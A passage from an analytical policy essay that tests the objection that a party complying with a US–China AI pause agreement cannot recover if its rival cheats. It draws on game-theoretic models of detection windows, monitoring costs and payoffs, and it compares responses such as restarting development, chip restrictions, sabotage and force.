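A government that finds out early that its rival has cheated could restart its own AI programme, cut off the cheater's chips or attack its data centres. Premise 4 of the objection, that the compliant party cannot recover once its rival has cheated, therefore holds only if these responses would come too late or not at all.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much time the other side might have to respond. He models an agreement like Plan A, in which a leading country and a follower both halt work on more capable AI, and asks what happens if the follower secretly continues.

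### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's follower starts six months behind. Its own research adds some capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap with the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

Suppose the gap is 100 points of capability when the leader stops. A follower that was six months behind and keeping pace was moving at 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 points a month. In a simplified version of the model, 3.4 of those points come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. After six months the gap is still 31 points, because diffusion has slowed to about 4 points a month. The follower needs another six months to close it. The formula for the catch-up time is

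ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 0.133 and u at 3.9, the answer is 12 months.

Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion rather than measuring it. He used the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which imply 81% in his full model. The simplified version would give 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

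ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. This supports Gan's figure for the lag and suggests that copying matters a great deal, but it doesn't show what share of monthly progress comes from copying.

### Why the window shrinks

If both countries keep to a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the research compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating later therefore closes the gap more quickly. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

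The less time the follower needs to catch up, the less time the other side has to respond to cheating. Inspectors who can find a violation within ten months would be quick enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found the violation.

### What the agreement is worth after paying for inspections

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. His payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's payoff first:

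| | Follower keeps the pause | Follower cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps the pause** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader cheats** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

He builds these numbers from simpler ones. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at 4, and they share control equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and racing costs 0.8. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

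The follower gains 0.7 by cheating successfully instead of complying, and loses 2.2 if the leader catches it in time and restarts. By the earlier detection formula, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating. At that level, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement would give little protection if the follower cheated anyway.

Inspectors need to work faster as the window shrinks. To have a 32% chance of finding a violation within 12 months, they need a system that finds one in 31 months on average. By the second anniversary of the pause, that average has to fall to 15 months. Faster detection costs more, which reduces what both countries gain from the agreement.

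| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to find a violation | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1.0. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both governments would prefer to race. The two options are equally good at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long.

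Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take six times as much monitoring as is needed to deter one, and would cost more than the whole agreement is worth. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

Gan varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Agreement holds until month |
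|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan's planned pause lasts 36 months. In the second case, after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the agreement does not break down at that point.

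### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example depends on copying because its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive even on the first day.

If the two countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts. Gan therefore asks how large the lead would have to be, in months of full-speed progress, to be decisive.

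| Lead that would be decisive | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never holds |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs. At half that cost, his formula gives an agreement that lasts about 11 months.

However, an agreement holds up better when both sides expect to do equally well in a race. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to cheat, and the agreement in the main example ends at month 2.9.

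The leader can cheat too. The main example assumes that China, the follower, would always have 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan calls his calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, so the month in which an agreement fails is not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appeared in every case he tried that had a window. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating engineering work to surpassing the best human scientists moved the main date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

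Gan's model counts only the resources used for monitoring. It leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections may expose military secrets. Including that danger would reduce how much monitoring both governments accept, and the agreement would end sooner. Inspectors in the model also never raise a false alarm. However, Gan considers only a single round of decisions, and repeated renewals might give both countries more reason to comply.

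In the model, the cheater's research capacity also grows throughout the pause, which makes sense if it can secretly use the new chips it declares. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a project confined to a hidden stock would not speed up this way. Copying also needs no compute in the model, but a real cheater would have to train the AI systems it copied, so a small hidden project might take much longer than 12 months to catch up.

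Premise 4 depends most on the assumption that a cheater wins as soon as it overtakes the halted leader. Under Gan's own calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for 36 months, the follower does overtake. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. The breach is decisive only if the follower can do something irreversible with its temporary lead.

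### Restarting the halted programme

Restarting development is the most direct answer, because a government can do it without persuading allies or finding the cheater's data centres. In Gan's calibration, a leader that restarts while still ahead could keep its lead by putting as little as 0.86% of its compute into making AI more capable. The figure is so low because the follower's own research is weak.

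How quickly the other side could answer depends on what the pause did to its laboratories. Gan's pause lets safety research continue, so researchers and chips stay in place. MIRI's agreement would limit a company like OpenAI to selling products built on existing models. Such a company would need time to rebuild its research teams, and in Gan's main example each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

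A government might also decide that restarting is worse than doing nothing. In the main example, the leader's payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits while the follower advances. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, while the extra spending and danger lower its payoff by 0.8. But Gan chose fairly mild risks for this example. In the scenario he uses for calibration, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would prefer to keep waiting, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. Six months of safety research makes a race safe enough for the threat to restart to be believable, and the agreement holds from about month 6 to month 10.

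If the danger is smaller, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but governments have less reason to sign. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement fails almost immediately at the main monitoring cost and lasts about five months at half that cost. A government that wants to rely on restarting therefore has to think AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause but not so dangerous that it would refuse to race.

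MIRI's staff do not fit that description, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. Scher and colleagues would mainly respond to a breach by stopping the cheater, but they acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Trade and chip restrictions

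Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual agreement. A similar threat might discourage cheating after both countries have signed.

Some restrictions take effect quickly. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that it also added licence requirements for chip exports to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares listed in Hong Kong fell 13% in two weeks. Hindustan Times'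 *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. The fall in share prices shows what investors expected, but the Reuters report is more direct evidence about AI development.

These measures affect computing power that a cheater rents or has yet to buy. They cannot recover chips already hidden in China, so if a covert project had stocked up in advance, they would punish the country more than they slowed the project. The United States also cannot threaten to impose restrictions that are already in force. If it cut China off completely before any agreement, it would have to restore some access during the agreement so that it could threaten to withdraw it later.

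Recent American policy gives Beijing reason to doubt such threats. GZERO Media says Trump backed down after China retaliated effectively in the 2025 trade war. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that his administration also dropped its presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. It then allowed sales case by case, with a 25% charge on each shipment and a cap of half the number sold in the United States. A Chinese leader might reasonably expect to bargain away any restrictions imposed after a breach. But the 2025 retaliation also suggests that China could respond effectively with economic measures if the United States cheated.

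### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose deterrence through sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. States could make this threat without a treaty, so a party that had complied with an agreement could still make it after the agreement failed.

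Sabotage can give a cheated state more time. On Gan's figures, a two-month delay in restarting brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. An attack that promptly set the cheater back by two months would cancel the effect of that delay. A government could also act on evidence that satisfied its own intelligence agencies, without first convincing allies.

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly an American and Israeli project. Stuxnet shows that a state can damage a secret programme with a cyberattack. But the damage was not permanent, since Iran still had thousands of centrifuges to bargain over in the nuclear deal five years later.

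MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops a forbidden action from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the action costly. Denial requires the saboteur to find the covert project and get into its systems, which a careful cheater would keep off outside networks. Punishment is easier because the cheater's declared data centres are large and in known locations. But the compliant party's data centres are just as exposed. If each side attacked the other's known sites, the cheater could end up with the advantage because only it would have a hidden project to fall back on.

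Sabotage could also wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. A government that wrongly suspected its rival of cheating might attack one of its data centres, and the rival would then have reason to suspect that the attacker wanted to get ahead.

### Force

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser could then ask for an inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the decision to send them. Those deadlines would take up little of even a 5.7-month window. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, though refusing would look bad.

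Under the treaty, a state with credible evidence could take stronger action without waiting for the council, which would review the decision afterwards. Except in emergencies, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans would come before cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacking state would have to publish its targets and say what would make it stop. The other parties would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or retaliate against it, but nobody could enforce that promise either.

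Scher and colleagues point to the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1994, the danger to Seoul helped deter the United States from attacking North Korea. An attack on data centres in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, and it would destroy a covert project only if the attacker knew the location of every important part.

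MIRI's "verification at gunpoint" assumes that leaders convinced of the danger would destroy unmonitored AI infrastructure even if the owner saw this as grounds for military retaliation. A leader who was less sure of the danger might back down, and a cheater would have a strong reason to test how sure the other side was.

### Whether a government would act

Iklé questioned whether governments would respond to a violation after finding it, and several past cases support his doubt. With AI, a government might also hesitate because it did not know how close the cheater was to success. MIRI suggests that international authorities could run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as a cheater might have, to estimate how far one could get. MIRI is undecided about the idea because the authorities might build the dangerous system themselves while trying to match a cheater that did not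 exist.

Gan assumes that the leader always restarts after a timely finding of cheating. If the follower thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, the detection rate needed to deter it doubles from 32% to 64%. That takes about 2.6 times as much monitoring, which in his main example costs too much even on the first day. An agreement could start only if the follower put the chance of a response at about 65% or more. Deterrence depends on the follower's belief, so a government's intention to respond doesn't help if its rival expects it to back down because it has done so before.

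Governments can make a response more believable by agreeing in advance, as Wagman proposes, on the steps that evidence of a breach would trigger. Harsher consequences also help. In Gan's model, a cheater who is caught gets a payoff of 1.0, the same as in an open race. If sanctions or sabotage were certain to reduce that to 0, the detection rate needed would fall to 22%, and the agreement in his main example would last until about month 31. This calculation leaves out the harm the penalty would do to the country imposing it, which is often why governments decide against one.

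## Which kinds of AI limit leave the compliant party exposed

A state that obeys a complete halt to AI research may end up worse off than it would be with no limit, as the objection concludes, because a cheat could overtake everyone who had stopped. But a promise to report accidents is also a limit, and a state gains very little by breaking it.

### From accident reports to a full halt

In his September essay, Amodei ranked four kinds of agreement with China from most to least feasible. As The Times of Israel lists them, the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next easiest would require testing new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI systems that can improve themselves would be harder, and the hardest would be a pause or other large cut in the overall pace of development.

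Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure a rate of self-improvement. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* said they had "no idea" how to measure such a limit.

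In November Amodei proposed a simpler version, a legally required waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He wants 60 to 90 days, according to a newsletter post that cites Reuters (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period.

The more the new model speeds up research, the more a cheat gains by skipping the wait. If the model makes research 20% faster, a company that waits 90 days loses 15 days, because it could have done the same work in 75 days with the model. If the model makes research three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. Over three such waits it would lose 180 days, about as long as the American lead over China. Amodei's claim is therefore sound while AI speeds up research modestly, but weaker if progress runs away, when the world would most need a speed limit.

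Daley argues for a less demanding agreement, in which each government declares large training runs in advance and only undeclared runs are violations. He considers this reciprocal warning weaker than a cap on capability but easier to agree on, because both sides can keep developing AI. It works only if a state would gain less from secrecy than it would lose from an emergency effort to catch up.

The least demanding proposals cover only accidents and emergencies. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with the AI model Astra, suggests quarterly meetings on dangers that neither country can handle alone and a system for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September, which is a first step toward this.

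The table compares these limits with a compute cap, a verified pause and MIRI's halt. Entries that cite a source are based on that source, and the others are inferences.

| Limit | What a cheat gains | How visible cheating is | What obeying costs | How fast the compliant party can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Less embarrassment | Poor, unless outsiders are harmed | Hints about weaknesses | It never stopped |
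| Advance notice of large runs | Surprise | Daley: large runs leave evidence before they finish | Daley: monitoring may reveal secrets | It never stopped |
| Ban on narrow uses | A weapon it may struggle to use | Poor | Little, if neither side wants the weapon | Slowly for the weapon, but other AI work never stopped |
| Testing before release | An earlier release, or a stronger model for internal use | Good for public models, poor for internal ones | Probably weeks of delay | At once |
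| Speed limit on self-improvement | Days or months per model | The New Indian Express: nobody can count it from outside | Amodei: little strategic advantage | Days, since the new model already exists |
| Compute cap | A larger model than the rules allow | Daley: large runs leave evidence before they finish | Part of the leader's lead | Weeks or months, to train a larger model |
| Verified pause | Gan: the lead in about 12 months, or sooner if it starts later | Good for large sites, poor for hidden chips | Months or years of progress | Quickly, if laboratories stay staffed |
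| Halt that includes research | Perhaps the only advanced project in the world | Fair for chips, poor for research | Scher and colleagues: new capabilities, but not existing AI | Slowly, because teams break up |

Several of the limits in the upper rows are hard to check, but they leave the compliant party only slightly exposed because its development never stops. The objection is much stronger against the limits in the last two rows, where the compliant party has stopped development and would have to restart it. Even under those limits, a party that cheats has to train its models on chips that inspectors may find.

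Limits that leave the compliant party less exposed also achieve less. As Downs and colleagues argued about arms treaties, governments find it easy to keep agreements that require little of them. An incident channel, for example, would not stop either country from training a dangerous model.

### Compared with an open race

A government that refuses a limit because its rival might break it gets an open race, which the rival might win anyway. Let G be how much better off the state is when both sides comply than in an open race, and L how much worse off it is when cheated on than in an open race. If p is the chance that the rival cheats successfully, signing is worthwhile when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or

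p < G/(G + L)

A limit is a trap only if being cheated on is worse than racing and p is above this threshold.

The game theory paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence in which a state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, everyone suffers a loss of C. The paper assumes that a racing winner keeps control 85% of the time and that a state observing a moratorium always keeps control.

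Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the two states are evenly matched and a successful cheat always wins. The payoffs are then

- both comply: 1 − W/2
- open race: 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C
- cheated on: 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C
- cheating successfully: 0.85 − 0.15C

| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost of losing control (C) | Both comply | Open race | Cheated on | Cheating successfully | Highest chance of being cheated at which signing pays |
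|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.15 | 0.70 | 35% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.45 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.50 | −0.65 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 55% |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by cheating than by complying. The others are what *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls trust dilemmas, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. The paper argues that states would race to superintelligence only if they expected a decisive military advantage from it, and that this is also when the danger of war and loss of control is greatest. But both governments have to believe in the danger to prefer cooperation, and Chinese policymakers reportedly doubt it.

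*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite. A catastrophe would hit every state no matter who caused it, so it lowers the payoff from holding back as much as the payoff from racing. The two effects cancel, and the choice depends on the fear of coming second. The same happens in the example, where C drops out and L works out at 0.425W. Greater danger makes a mutual deal more valuable, but it does not improve the payoff from being cheated on relative to the payoff from racing.

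This depends on the assumption that two racing states are no more likely to cause a disaster than one cheat working alone. If racing made both states careless and doubled the risk to 30%, the open race in the second row would be worth −0.55, which is worse than the −0.45 from being cheated on. The state should then sign no matter how likely cheating is. Gan also assumes in his main example that a second racer doubles the risk, but he values control over AI so highly that racing is still better than being cheated on.

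The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". In the example, that view means setting W to 1. With C at 1, raising W from 0.5 to 1 cuts the acceptable chance of being cheated from 55% to 35%. Leaders who say that winning is everything therefore make a deal harder to justify, whether or not they are right.

### Restraint by one side

A state that slows down alone has no agreement for its rival to break, but if the rival carries on, the state ends up in the same position as a party that was cheated. Critics often treat a mutual deal as if it were unilateral restraint, but a mutual deal gives the compliant party at least a chance that its rival will also stop, and usually some way of checking.

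The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei supports a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which is partly why he wants to keep the controls on chip exports. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too, willingly or not.

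If the United States slowed its AI development, China might automatically slow down to some extent. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be more than a year behind if it could not follow closely gives this some support. The United States might therefore be able to pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, though a long pause would still lose it.

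Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would take that risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Changing what the rival believes can also make one-sided restraint safer. The New Indian Express discusses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting once it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but restricting its chips does not stop it. In the example with W at 1, raising C from 1 to 3 also makes complying better for the rival than cheating. Reports of serious AI incidents might persuade a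 sceptical government, so a channel for sharing them could help lead to a more demanding agreement.

### Deals without trust

Under Wagman's plan, neither side would have to slow down until one of the agreed warning signs appeared, so the compliant party would be exposed only once it had slowed down. But a government that wanted to cheat could keep quiet about signs that only its laboratories would see, such as increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate evaluations.

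Goldstein and Salib rely on bargaining power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was to collaborate. Their 2026 proposal adds the threat of throttling. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so the proposal's terms could not simply freeze the American lead.

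The first row of the example shows a difficulty with this, since the threat of throttling could make China more willing to sign but the United States less willing. Suppose throttling would cut China's chance of winning an open race from 50% to 30%, while a mutual pause still gave each side an equal chance. China would then sign if it put the chance of being cheated below 61%, up from 35%. But the United States would now expect to do well in a race, and would sign only if it put the chance of being cheated below 8%.

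The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China*, written by a former State Department specialist in arms control with Russia, says that China has little willingness to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety. If so, p is high, and only limits with a small L are worth signing.

Other critics think the easier deals are safe but too weak. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and objects that Amodei says little about international coordination. Similarly, Wagman's plan relies on brakes that work only after a warning sign, which may leave too little time to make AI safe.

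### Agreements designed to survive cheating

A short agreement can help protect the compliant party. If it lasts six months and lapses unless both governments renew it, a suspicious government can leave by declining to renew, without having to prove a violation or persuade its allies. This could remove much of the delay that Iklé worried about. But a secret project keeps its gains when the agreement is renewed, so four undetected terms give it two years of work. Because of Gan's shrinking window, inspections would also have to improve with each renewal.

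Governments could also commit in stages. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will cheat. If an initial limit on training runs has G and L both equal to 1, the state can accept up to a 50% chance, so it signs. For a full pause with G at 3 and L at 10, it can accept only 23%. If inspectors would catch a cheat 60% of the time in the first year and they find nothing, the estimated chance falls to

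(0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 21%

The state can now sign the full pause too. A patient rival might defeat this approach by complying with the first stage and cheating only on the second, where it has more to gain.

A pause can instead have a fixed end date, after which both sides restart whether or not anyone has found a violation. In Gan's main calibration, a follower that cheated unnoticed throughout a 36-month pause took the lead, but the original leader restarted on schedule and was still first to build AI better than the best human scientists. But both sides know when the race will resume and can stockpile chips for it.

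All these designs depend on the compliant party's ability to resume quickly. It could keep its research teams together on safety work, store copies of its unfinished models and keep its data centres running. MIRI's halt would deliberately remove most of this ability, because the same preparations would make the halt easier to break.

### Compute held in reserve

Plan A lets both countries keep adding data centres, so the compliant party would have plenty of chips if it had to restart. Tom Davidson thinks the chips would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. His argument, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, starts from a pause in software progress in about 2030.

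Total compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore produce an explosion 25 (5²) times faster than one in 2030, and a collapse in 2040 would produce one about 600 (5⁴) times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, leaving no time for a considered response.

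How much this matters depends on how likely a collapse is. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant annual rate, that would be about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years.

The AI Futures Project suggests two answers. The first is the version of *Plan A* that mainly limits compute. It would leave less compute available for a race if the deal collapsed, but any chips a cheat had hidden would be a larger share of the total. The second is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the two sides would place or build their large data centres so that the chips could be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed.

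Destroying the declared chips would protect each side from the other's, but it would also leave the compliant party without the means to restart. A participant in the discussion at *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. That would be a severe disadvantage while the declared data centres were running, but if both sides had destroyed them, the covert project could have more compute than its rival had left.
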